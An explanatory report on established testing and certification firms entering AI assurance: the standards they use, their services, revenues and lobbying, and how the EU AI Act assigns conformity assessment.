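# Established testing and certification companies in AI assurance, and whether they are independent enough

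## How testing, inspection and certification work

Testing, inspection and certification means checking products, installations and organisations against stated requirements and reporting the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves. Established testing companies such as TÜV SÜD, DEKRA, SGS, Bureau Veritas and BSI have long been paid to do this for lifts, medical devices and factories. They now also sell AI assurance, which means measuring or checking an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting to someone who has to rely on the result. People in AI policy disagree about whether this work should be done by these firms, developers, specialist organisations founded to test advanced models, or government institutes. Much of the argument depends on what a certificate is and who vouches for it, and the industry defined its terms for both long before AI.

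### Tests, inspections and certificates

Testing, inspection and certification are all forms of conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the term as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. The subject may be a product, an installation, a person, an organisation or a claim, and the assessment may show that it does not meet the requirements.

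Testing means determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, such as pulling a steel sample until it breaks and recording the force. Inspection means examining an object and deciding whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement when those requirements are general rather than detailed. An audit gathers information and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand, often about how an organisation runs its processes. Certification is the last step, in which an outside body reviews the evidence, decides whether the object meets the requirements and, if so, issues a statement saying so. ISO notes that this statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

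The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who performs them. A first party assesses something it makes or provides itself. The term for this in EU product law is internal control. A consultant whom the developer hires and directs counts as a first party. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does when auditing a supplier. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO lists regulators that protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users. On that reading, a government institute that tests AI models would also be a second party.

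Independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which ISO explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. An assessor that takes no orders from a client is independent of it, but may still have a commercial reason to keep that client happy. The definition of a third party does not mention payment.

### Who checks the assessor

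A certificate from an unknown body gives little assurance, so the trade has added further levels of standards and checks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI assessment from two of the European standards organisations, describes five levels, from bottom to top. The first is the law or standard that sets requirements for the object being assessed. The second is the rules for assessing that particular kind of object, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management systems. The third is the general standards for assessment. The fourth is accreditation, a national accreditation body's formal finding that an assessor is competent and impartial for a named task. The fifth is ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies themselves.

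The general standards divide by type of work:

- ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), numbered ISO/IEC 17025, covers laboratories.
- ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), numbered ISO/IEC 17020, covers inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO (2015) published, covers bodies that audit and certify management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products processes and services* notes that such schemes may combine initial testing with an assessment of the supplier's quality system and later surveillance.

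The inspection standard is the newest of these. Its 2026 edition reduces the three classes of independence (A, B and C) to two, Type A and all others. According to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, it also strengthens the impartiality requirements, and inspection bodies have three years to adopt it.

Each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit that acts with public authority over private assessors, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German body. Accreditation bodies evaluate each other, and since 1 January 2026 a single organisation has run that peer evaluation worldwide (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*, 2026). The chain of checks therefore ends with peers, not a higher authority.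 Certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation unless a law or a customer demands it (ISO, *How to become a certification body*), so a buyer who sees only the word "certified" cannot tell whether anyone has checked the certifier.

### Certificates for products and certificates for processes

A product certificate covers a specific product, such as a model of helmet or a pressure vessel, while a management-system certificate covers an organisation's processes. The best-known management-system certificate is for ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems, which are an organisation's documented processes for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting what it makes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI.

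Management-system certification is easy to confuse with product certification. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the IAF, the accreditation bodies' former international forum, sets out what customers may conclude from a certificate. They may expect the organisation to understand the requirements on its products, control its processes and correct its faults, but may not conclude that every product conforms, that the product is better than a rival's, or that anyone has certified the product. Bureau Veritas gives its clients the same warning about management-system certificates and forbids them to use its mark in ways that suggest product certification.

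The statement still makes a claim about products, since its main outcome is that a certified organisation "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". Sound processes should lead to sound products, and the certificate would have little commercial value if nobody believed that. The strength of this link in practice is an empirical question, and it is important for AI.

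Normally the organisation being assessed chooses the assessor and pays for the work. Under EU product law, the manufacturer chooses the outside assessor in several of the procedures that CEN-CENELEC list. Jacobs and colleagues report that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private assessors hired this way. Whether the arrangement skews findings is a separate empirical question.

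### From ships and boilers to listed companies

The trade has also tried charging the people who use its ratings instead of the clients it rates. Lloyd's Register began in London in 1760 and paid its ship surveyors from subscriptions to its annual Register Book, according to its *Brief history*. Subscribers needed the ratings because a merchant or insurer would otherwise have had to examine each ship in person or trust second-hand reports, according to a University of Oxford case study. Shipowners disliked a 1797 change that favoured London-built vessels, and a rival register followed. The two merged in 1834 because neither drew enough subscribers, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*, though they had been splitting one market. Bureau Veritas, founded in Antwerp in 1828, also started by supplying information to marine insurers, according to its *Our History*.

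The other branch began with steam boilers, and there the owners paid for inspection. After a boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery in 1865, operators in Baden pooled their resources for voluntary inspection on an English model, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. Similar associations spread across Germany and became the TÜVs. TÜV Rheinland's own history counts 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from about 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. Inspection may not explain the whole fall, since the figures have no comparison group and the associations were also training stokers and drafting rules for boiler plate in those years. TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* credits the English association with a tenth of the accidents that occurred under Prussia's state inspectors. But it also describes most of those inspectors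 as lacking the expertise for the job, so the difference may be due more to competence than to private or public control. In 1900 German law gave the associations power over non-members' boilers as well. They later expanded into lifts, pressure vessels and cars, and from 2002 competitors could also inspect German lifts and boilers.

Ownership today varies. SGS and Bureau Veritas are listed companies with outside shareholders. TÜV Rheinland and DEKRA each belong to an association, and TÜV SÜD belongs to an association and a foundation. A foundation owns DNV, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, owns Lloyd's Register. BSI, which is also Britain's national standards body, has a royal charter and no shareholders. A firm without outside shareholders is under less pressure to pay dividends, but it competes for the same clients as the listed firms and depends on the same kind of fees.

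### A pressure vessel, and then an AI system

A chemical plant in the EU might order a steel vessel to hold compressed gas. The Pressure Equipment Directive states in general terms what makes such a vessel safe. EN 13445 turns this into a list of permitted steels, rules for welding and formulas for wall thickness. It is a harmonised standard, which means a European technical standard whose users are presumed to comply with the law once the European Commission has cited it.

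The manufacturer does the calculations, assembles the technical file and picks a notified body, which is an assessor that an EU member state has designated for assessments under EU product law. How much this body does depends on the procedure. EU law has a menu of them, lettered A to H, which CEN-CENELEC describe:

| Module | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself |
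| B | A notified body examines a design or specimen and certifies the type; a further module covers production |
| G | A notified body verifies every single product |
| H | A notified body assesses the manufacturer's full quality system |
| H1 | As H, plus an examination of the product's design |

Module G is a natural choice for a one-off vessel. The notified body's engineers review the calculations, check the steel against its material certificates, and examine the welders' qualifications and the images of the welds. The vessel is then filled with water for a proof test, in which it must hold a pressure well above its permitted maximum. If it passes, the notified body issues a certificate for that vessel, and the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Inspectors check the vessel for corrosion and cracks at intervals during its working life.

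The first difficulty in assessing an AI system is setting the requirements. Boiler engineers had a short list of causes of failure, which TÜV NORD gives as poor maintenance, design flaws, excessive pressure and overheating from lack of water. The associations could write rules against each. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a system that answers open-ended questions or sorts job applicants can fail, and developers keep discovering new failures after release. The requirements therefore stay general, so the verdict depends more on the assessor's judgement.

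Testing also shows much less about an AI system than about a pressure vessel. A sound vessel that holds at one pressure will hold at any lower pressure, so one proof test covers them all. Inputs to an AI system can't be ranked this way. A model can handle a hard case and fail on an easier one, or change its answer when a user rewords the question, so passing a test shows little about cases outside it.

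CEN-CENELEC report that under the old EU medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to use module H or H1, because software can't be tested exhaustively and assurance can come only from how the maker develops and monitors it. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no software manufacturer that has chosen the product-based route of modules B, D or F instead. Jacobs and colleagues say the AI Act's procedure for outside assessment largely mirrors H1, but they doubt that all the procedures the Act borrows from older product laws suit the risks of AI.

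The certifiers' own interests may also explain why assessors look at processes. Galland (2017), in *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation*, argues that the big certifiers advise regulators to write rules about systems because such rules suit the certifiers' own organisations and their networks of foreign subsidiaries. This explanation and the technical one can both be true, since exhaustive testing of software is impossible in practice whoever profits from that fact. But the technical argument doesn't establish that auditing processes is enough, and the companies' advice on that point deserves somewhat less weight because they have an interest in it.

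A type certificate assumes that later products match the specimen the assessor examined. This is easier to ensure with copies of the same software, which are identical, than with steel products, where a single unit can have a bad weld. But a developer who updates the software by retraining the model, replacing it with another or changing its standing instructions has a different product, perhaps within weeks of the assessment. Someone then has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new assessment.

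Ship classification is the nearest precedent for certifying something that changes in use. *Classification Societies Key Role* (2022), published by the classification societies' own association, IACS, explains that a ship stays "in class" only while periodic and non-periodic surveys show that it still meets the rules. An AI certificate could work the same way, but surveys would have to be much more frequent, because a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a hull corrodes over years. Frequent surveys need either inexpensive tests or standing access to the system.

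Accreditation bodies face the same problem when they check assessors. An accreditation body can compare a laboratory's pressure gauge with a reference instrument, but no such instrument exists for a test of whether a model misleads its users. The body has to judge the assessor's method on its reasoning, which takes much the same scarce expertise as the test itself.

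## What the companies sell for AI and what they stand to gain

Most of the law that would require an outside assessment of AI does not apply yet, but established testing companies already have a range of AI services on sale. That law is the EU AI Act of 2024. It attaches strict requirements and a conformity assessment to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The companies' services fall into four kinds:

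| Service | What the assessor examines | How | What the client receives | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The organisation's processes for managing AI | Audit of documents, records and practice | Management-system certificate | None of its own |
| Voluntary seal or attestation | One AI system, or the documents about it | Document review, sometimes with tests | Seal, attestation or test report | None of its own, and no right to the CE mark |
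| Readiness assessment or training | Gaps between current practice and a law or standard | Gap analysis, courses | List of gaps, or proof of training | None of its own |
| Legally required assessment | The system's documentation, the maker's quality management system, or both | Procedure set by law | Certificate from a notified body | The maker needs it before selling the system in the EU |

### Certificates for AI management systems

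An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 looks at who is responsible for AI in an organisation, how the organisation identifies risks, and how it checks and corrects its own work. As with other management-system certificates, the first audit has two stages. The auditor checks the documents, then whether staff follow them. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

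Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply for certification, according to BSI's *Building trust in AI* (2025). A bank that only buys AI tools can therefore hold the same certificate as the company that developed them, and some AI developers hold one. The Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie, has accredited BSI to audit AI management systems against this standard, but the accreditation does not cover tests of a model.

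The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't satisfy the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. The European standard written for that duty is EN 18286. According to SGS's *EU AI Act Compliance & Assurance Services*, ISO/IEC 42001 is a general foundation for governing AI, and EN 18286 builds on the same principles with requirements specific to high-risk systems. SGS recommends ISO/IEC 42001 to many organisations as a first step towards EN 18286, and sells assessments against both. The advice is reasonable because the two standards cover similar ground, but a client who follows it pays for two assessments, and the Act does not require the ISO/IEC 42001 one.

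### Seals and attestations for single systems

The voluntary products for single AI systems vary considerably in how much testing they involve, and the amount is hard to judge from their names.

TÜV SÜD sells an Attestation of Conformity to manufacturers who want an outside opinion before starting any legal procedure. Its assessors review the technical documentation required by Article 11 of the AI Act and attest that the product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements. Two attestations can therefore cover different requirements, and a customer has to read the scope to find out which. TÜV SÜD states that the attestation does not replace the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to affix the CE mark. The attestation is mainly useful for finding out how far the product still is from compliance.

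TÜV Saarland offers a seal called "Geprüfte KI-Anwendung", or "tested AI application". The published requirements in TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and come to 19 items under seven headings. The applicant needs, among other things:

- a policy for using the AI application and an assessment of its impact on the people affected
- complete technical documentation and logs of events during operation
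- records of where the data came from and whether they suit the purpose
- proof that it processes personal data lawfully

The applicant must have defined procedures for evaluating the system's quality, safety and reliability, and for acting on deviations. None of the 19 items sets an error rate or any other level of performance the system must reach. An assessor may well try the system out, but the published requirements don't oblige anyone to. The German word *geprüft* can mean "examined" as well as "tested", so the name is defensible, but a consumer who saw the seal on a chatbot would probably assume that TÜV Saarland had tested the chatbot's answers.

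TÜV SÜD's mark for low-risk AI is closer to traditional product testing. It is for systems that are not subject to the AI Act's strict requirements. The first uses are driverless vehicles that carry goods inside factories and warehouses, and algorithms that make automatic sliding doors waste less of a building's energy. TÜV SÜD writes a separate test programme for each application, covering, for example, energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. These applications are relatively easy to assess. A door controller, for instance, has one task, and an assessor can measure how much energy it saves.

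The Austrian venture TRUSTIFAI claims to certify a wider range of systems. TÜV AUSTRIA owns it together with a software research centre in Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Its scheme, TRUSTED AI, covers performance metrics, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the venture. The assessors check whether a system demonstrably has the quality it needs for a defined area of use. A verdict is more feasible because they don't have to judge every possible use, but the certificate in effect stops applying once a customer uses the system for something else. The venture reports having used the method in numerous projects, but doesn't say how many projects there were or how many systems failed.

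SGS has the most detailed public list of tests on the behaviour of models. It covers chatbots and the large language models behind them, computer vision, recommendation engines and other neural networks. SGS offers to test:

- performance within stated operating conditions, and known limitations
- robustness to edge cases, altered inputs and data unlike the training data
- resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads)
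- leakage of personal data
- differences in results between groups of people
- whether users can get a timely and relevant explanation of an output

The client receives an evaluation report with reproducible metrics and an "evidence pack" that links each requirement to results and gaps. If the client shares this test report, readers can learn more about the system from it than from a seal. But a list of test types doesn't show how well SGS carries out the tests. Resistance to jailbreaks in particular depends on the skill of the people attacking the model and how much time they have.

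Developers of low-risk systems can also do without an outside assessor. In November 2025 the German project MISSION KI published a voluntary quality standard for AI below the high-risk threshold, along with an online testing portal. The partners were VDE, a German technology association that also tests and certifies products, the accounting firm PwC Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, and TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of TÜV companies. The standard sets out six quality dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability. A company decides which dimensions are important for its application, works through the criteria, and produces a report on how far the system meets them. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) calls the procedure "independently executable", meaning that the company can run it alone. The result is a first-party assessment, though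 VDE expects companies to show it to investors and customers and to use it in public tenders.

Established testing companies helped to write the MISSION KI standard for self-assessment, which is a slight reason to doubt that they always push for outside testing. But the standard covers only systems for which the law requires no outside assessment, and a company that has already organised its evidence under the standard would be an easier client for a paid seal later.

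### Readiness assessments and training

Readiness services help a client prepare for a certificate or for the law. BSI sells a "pre-certification" assessment, which it describes as informal and advisory. BSI compares the client's AI management system with ISO/IEC 42001 and points out weaknesses that could prevent certification. TÜV SÜD and SGS sell gap assessments against the AI Act, and TRUSTIFAI offers a first review, then gap analysis, technical inspection and finally certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV SÜD and TÜV AI.Lab also provide a free online tool that gives a first indication of a system's risk class. A user who learns that a system is high-risk has an obvious reason to contact TÜV SÜD.

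Training is the easiest of these services to sell because it doesn't involve judging the buyer's product. TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025) reports that the company offers about 50 AI courses for companies and individuals, and that the most popular topics include AI compliance and the legal requirements of the AI Act. DEKRA's *Geschäftsbericht 2024/2025* (2025) reports that the company was offering AI training by the end of 2024, alongside risk assessments, test methods and services for quality management systems. The AI Act has therefore brought these companies business well before anyone needs a notified body's certificate under it.

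A gap assessment can make a system safer by finding faults while they are still cheap to correct. But the company that advises a client on how to pass may later decide whether the client has passed. Accreditation standards restrict companies from doing both, though the existence of these restrictions doesn't show how well they work.

### Assessments that the law requires

Notified bodies already assess some AI because they assess the products that contain it. By September 2025 BSI had completed more than 50 reviews of AI systems under the EU's rules for medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, for manufacturers in over 15 countries. The products ranged from MRI technology to dental software. Manufacturers cannot lawfully sell devices in the relevant risk classes in the EU without a notified body's certificate, so these reviews have legal force that the seals lack. BSI's count is also the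 best numerical evidence of practical experience with AI that any of these companies has published, though BSI does not report how many systems it rejected or sent back for changes.

The AI Act will require further assessments. BSI was seeking designation as a notified body under the Act in September 2025. SGS is already a notified body under the rules for medical devices, in vitro diagnostics, radio equipment and machinery. But the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

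The companies describe the size of this legal role differently. TÜV SÜD tells manufacturers that a notified body must verify AI products "in higher risk classes". This is broader than the Act, which lets developers rely on internal control for most of the uses in Annex III. BSI is more careful and expects to assess a limited set of AI systems. SGS warns of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but that is the Act's maximum for prohibited practices, and the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is lower. A manufacturer that relied on these sales texts to understand the law would overestimate both its need for an outside assessor and the penalty for going without one.

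### Revenues and acquisitions

These are large companies, and AI is probably still a small part of their business. SGS's *2025 Full Year Results* (2026) show sales of CHF 6,945 million and adjusted operating income of CHF 1,108 million, a margin of 16%. Bureau Veritas had revenue of €6.5 billion in 2025, and DEKRA (2026) reported €4.4 billion, up 3.4% from the year before.

None of the three gives a figure for AI in these headline results. SGS comes closest with a group of services it calls Digital Trust, which covers both AI and cybersecurity, but its *Another year of excellent performance* combines Digital Trust with sustainability services. Together the two are growing by more than 15% a year without counting acquisitions, against 5.6% for SGS as a whole, and had reached over three quarters of their 2027 sales target by the end of 2025. This growth explains why SGS's management wants more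 of this business, but the figures don't show how much of it comes from AI. Bureau Veritas names cybersecurity, renewables, power and sustainability among the fields in which it wants to build new strongholds, but not AI.

These companies have not published their AI revenue, so it is hard to judge how strong the motive is. For scale, an AI business with sales of €44 million would be 1% of DEKRA's revenue. Forecasts from market research firms can't replace the missing figures, because outsiders have no way to check them against the companies' actual AI revenue.

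Acquisitions and partnerships show where the companies expect growth. SGS bought CertX, a certifier that works on AI, cybersecurity and functional safety, in December 2024 and launched Digital Trust in October 2025. In between, CertX joined a programme run by the chip maker Nvidia. The company's Halos inspection lab checks whether carmakers and other developers have safely integrated their products with Nvidia's technology. The American accreditation body ANAB has accredited the lab. CertX recognises the lab's inspection reports, and SGS can use them in its own assessments, according to CanadianSME's *SGS, with CertX, Now Offering Expanded DIGITAL TRUST Services*, a reprint of an SGS press release. Using the reports avoids duplicate work, but part of the evidence then comes from Nvidia, which sells technology used in the products being assessed.

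BSI chose a partnership instead and uses automated tools from Citadel AI, a Japanese company, to test for bias, fairness and robustness. Bureau Veritas has a product with Amazon Web Services. These deals suggest that the companies could not build everything they needed quickly enough with their existing staff. They don't show that the companies lack expertise of their own, since laboratories in every field buy instruments from other companies.

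### What mandatory testing would add

A legal requirement for assessment is worth more to these companies than the assessment fee alone. Clients can drop a voluntary seal when budgets are tight or the assessor is too strict, but a manufacturer that needs a certificate to sell its product has to buy one from a designated body. New assessments after major updates should also bring repeat business. Demand for gap assessments and training would rise too, as clients prepare for an examination they can fail.

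How much the certification companies gain from the AI Act depends on where lawmakers draw the line between internal control and third-party assessment. Many makers of medical devices and machinery already have a notified body, so the Act mostly adds work to an existing contract. Developers of software for hiring or credit scoring typically have none, so requiring them to use an outside assessor would bring the certification companies new clients. Because of the postponement, companies that have already hired staff and applied for designation must wait until the end of 2027 or later for the revenue. In the meantime, they can sell voluntary products.

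Lawmakers should expect advice from a company that has invested in testing AI to favour rules that increase demand for its services. Its financial interest doesn't make those rules bad, and it may know better than most how often AI systems fail. Germany's lobby register gives some idea of what the companies have asked for.

### What the companies asked German lawmakers for

The Lobbyregister is a public register in which organisations disclose their lobbying of the German parliament and federal government. TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, spent between €1.12 million and €1.13 million on lobbying in 2025 and had the equivalent of 6.33 full-time staff working on it, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV-Verband e.V* (2026). This was equal to about 30% of its income from membership fees, and TÜV SÜD, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland each paid more than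 a tenth of those fees. The entry lists 64 projects, on subjects from driving schools to military procurement, and gives no separate figure for spending on AI.

TÜV-Verband spent €1.35 million to €1.36 million on lobbying in 2023, according to its earlier Lobbyregister entry (2025), and €1.10 million to €1.11 million in 2024, according to the entry from February 2026. Spending was higher in 2023, when the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, but any of the other subjects the association lobbies on could account for the difference.

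The companies also report their own lobbying spending, again for all subjects together. DEKRA reported €900,001 to €910,000 for 2025 in its Lobbyregister entry (2026), and TÜV NORD reported €620,001 to €630,000 for 2024 in its entry from 2025. TÜV Rheinland reported €300,001 to €310,000 for 2025. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags TÜV Rheinland AG* (2026) lists no full-time equivalent staff for lobbying and names only the company's chief executive, Michael Fübi. According to the entry, he is also deputy chair of TÜV-Verband's governing board and lobbies mostly on behalf of associations. Adding the companies' sums to the association's could count some money twice, since the companies fund the association.

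The register is more informative about what the companies want. According to Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026), TÜV-Verband wants the AI Act carried out with a high level of protection, high EU-wide standards, and a single market that relies on third-party assessment and notified bodies. It also asks governments to extend existing designations to AI and avoid "double notification". For example, a body that a member state has already designated for medical devices would have AI added to that designation instead of having to apply again from the beginning.

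There is a good practical argument for extending existing designations to cover AI, since designation is slow and a manufacturer gains nothing from having two bodies examine one device. It would also give the established testing companies a head start over specialist evaluators, which have no designation to extend. The risk to the public depends on how thoroughly the authorities check a body's competence in AI before they extend its designation, because experience with the hardware of a medical scanner is weak evidence that a body can test the model inside it.

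TÜV-Verband registered another project on the Digital Omnibus in February 2026, under a title that openly describes the work as in the interests of the testing bodies. Lobbyregister's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) lists its requests: workable designation procedures, the rapid creation of national testing and market surveillance structures, no reduction in protection, and clear rules on documentation, supervised trials of AI systems and testing general-purpose AI models. On 20 February, TÜV-Verband sent an 11-page statement to members of parliament, the Chancellery and four ministries. TÜV Rheinland registered the same project in June. Its Lobbyregister entry is not evidence of a separate company position, because it repeats the association's text so closely that it still names TÜV-Verband as the party making the demands.

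The request about general-purpose models is the most relevant to advanced AI, since these include the models behind the leading chatbots. DEKRA makes the same request in its own entry on the Omnibus. Neither DEKRA nor TÜV-Verband says in its entry who should do the testing, so the entries show an interest in this market but not a demand for a legal monopoly. They also don't directly support Galland's argument that big certifiers steer regulators towards rules about systems and processes, because the requests are mostly about who may do assessments and under what procedure.

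The most specific request came in an open letter of 11 March, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). In it, TÜV-Verband, DEKRA and TÜV AI.Lab opposed some proposals for the Omnibus that would have moved high-risk products into section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's common requirements would not apply directly. Lawmakers would then have had to write AI rules into each product law separately. The three organisations argued that the laws on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment contain no specific requirements for AI, and that nobody could guarantee when, or whether, they would be added. They also argued that separate product rules would cost manufacturers more than one common set.

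The companies had money at stake, because a delay in the requirements would also delay the work of assessing compliance with them. But AlgorithmWatch, the Open Knowledge Foundation and The Future Society, civil-society groups that do not sell product tests, signed the same letter, which makes the position harder to dismiss as purely commercial. In the letter, the signatories support only keeping common requirements for high-risk products. They do not ask for outside assessment of the hiring and credit-scoring systems that developers may assess themselves.

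## What the EU AI Act requires of outside assessors

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk AI systems: biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in regulated products that have to go to a notified body anyway. Developers assess the other high-risk systems themselves. Frontier chat models have separate duties that include no conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), rewrote the part of Article 43 on regulated products, so accounts from before July 2026 are partly out of date.

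An AI system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III or because it is, or is part of, a product covered by a law listed in Annex I. For Annex III uses, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself but has to document its reasoning and register the system. Under the Annex I route, an AI system is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the listed law requires a third party to assess that product.

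The same requirements apply to high-risk systems of both kinds. Articles 8 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 adds the quality management system. Article 43 settles who checks all this, and the answer differs greatly between four familiar kinds of AI:

| System | Why the Act covers it | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
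|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at a distance | Biometric use in Annex III | A notified body, or the developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| CV-screening tool | Employment use in Annex III | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Medical device under Annex I | The notified body that assesses the device | 2 August 2028 |
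| Frontier chat model | General-purpose AI model | Nobody, in the sense of a conformity assessment; the European Commission supervises | 2 August 2025 |

### Remote face recognition

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines remote biometric identification as recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. An example is a camera system that picks out banned visitors in a stadium crowd. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face doesn't count, because the phone compares one face with one record.

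A provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards must follow Annex VII, which works like this:

1. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system.
2. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, the data used to train and test the system.
3. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it has to test the system itself.
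4. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
6. It returns for periodic audits and may test the system again.

The notified body has a lot of discretion in the third step. It does not have to run its own tests if the provider's tests are satisfactory, so two bodies could do very different amounts of testing for the same kind of certificate.

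Under Article 43, a provider of face recognition may choose internal control instead of outside assessment if it has fully applied harmonised standards for the requirements on the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15. The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, does not give providers this choice because it covers quality management systems, which fall under Article 17. In EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC set out processes for identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, managing changes over a system's life and consulting the people the system affects. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission was expected to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal later in 2026, which will help providers only with Article 17.

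Demand for outside assessment of biometric systems therefore depends on standards committees. Once they finish the remaining standards and the Commission cites them, every use in Annex III can go through internal control. Developers of face recognition will then need a notified body only if they depart from the standards, though they can still choose to use one.

The Act also makes an exception for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. A public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for these systems, so commercial assessors do not assess some of the most sensitive uses of face recognition.

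### A CV-screening tool

A tool that ranks job applicants falls under the employment heading of Annex III, and its provider must follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. The exemption for narrow tasks will rarely apply, because it excludes systems that profile people.

Under Annex VI, the provider examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It also checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider sees the documentation unless an authority asks for it. Lawmakers chose internal control partly because certifiers' experience lay in product safety and these uses carry different risks.

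Jacobs and colleagues point to another difference between internal control under Annex VI and assessment under Annex VII, besides the lack of an outside assessor. Under internal control, the provider checks its quality management system once, with no equivalent of the notified body's return visits.

Under either annex, software that changes after certification needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". The definition that Osborne Clarke reproduce excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the first assessment. A provider could therefore retrain its CV-screening model every month without a new assessment, as long as it had described the retraining beforehand and kept to the plan. This exclusion is practical, since a full assessment every month would be unworkable. But under internal control, the company that would bear the cost of a new assessment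 also decides whether a change is substantial.

### AI in a medical device

Software that looks for tumours in scans normally needs a notified body's certificate under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer follows only the procedure in the device law, and the notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to its checks. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III of the AI Act, the product law's procedure applies.

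Lawmakers changed their minds about how much of Annex VII notified bodies should add to the product procedures. The original Act included only the parts on examining the technical documentation, demanding tests and, if necessary, gaining access to the model. Jacobs and colleagues criticised this because several product laws let a notified body approve a product without auditing the manufacturer's quality management system. They considered a one-off examination inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict.

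The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added the audit but removed the checks on the system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would fix one weakness by creating the opposite one. If a manufacturer used Module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, nobody would have had to examine the AI itself.

In the final text, the European Union kept the checks on the system and added the audit and the later surveillance. This meets both objections, but it also means more work for notified bodies and manufacturers than either earlier version.

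A few product laws, such as those on toys and some watercraft, still let a manufacturer assess its own product without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus adds that a manufacturer need not go to an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

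This wording also helps with a dispute over which products count as high-risk. Read literally, Article 6 would exclude products with such an option, because the law covering them doesn't strictly require third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued for treating them as high-risk anyway. The new text supports that view because it refers to high-risk systems in products whose makers rely on standards.

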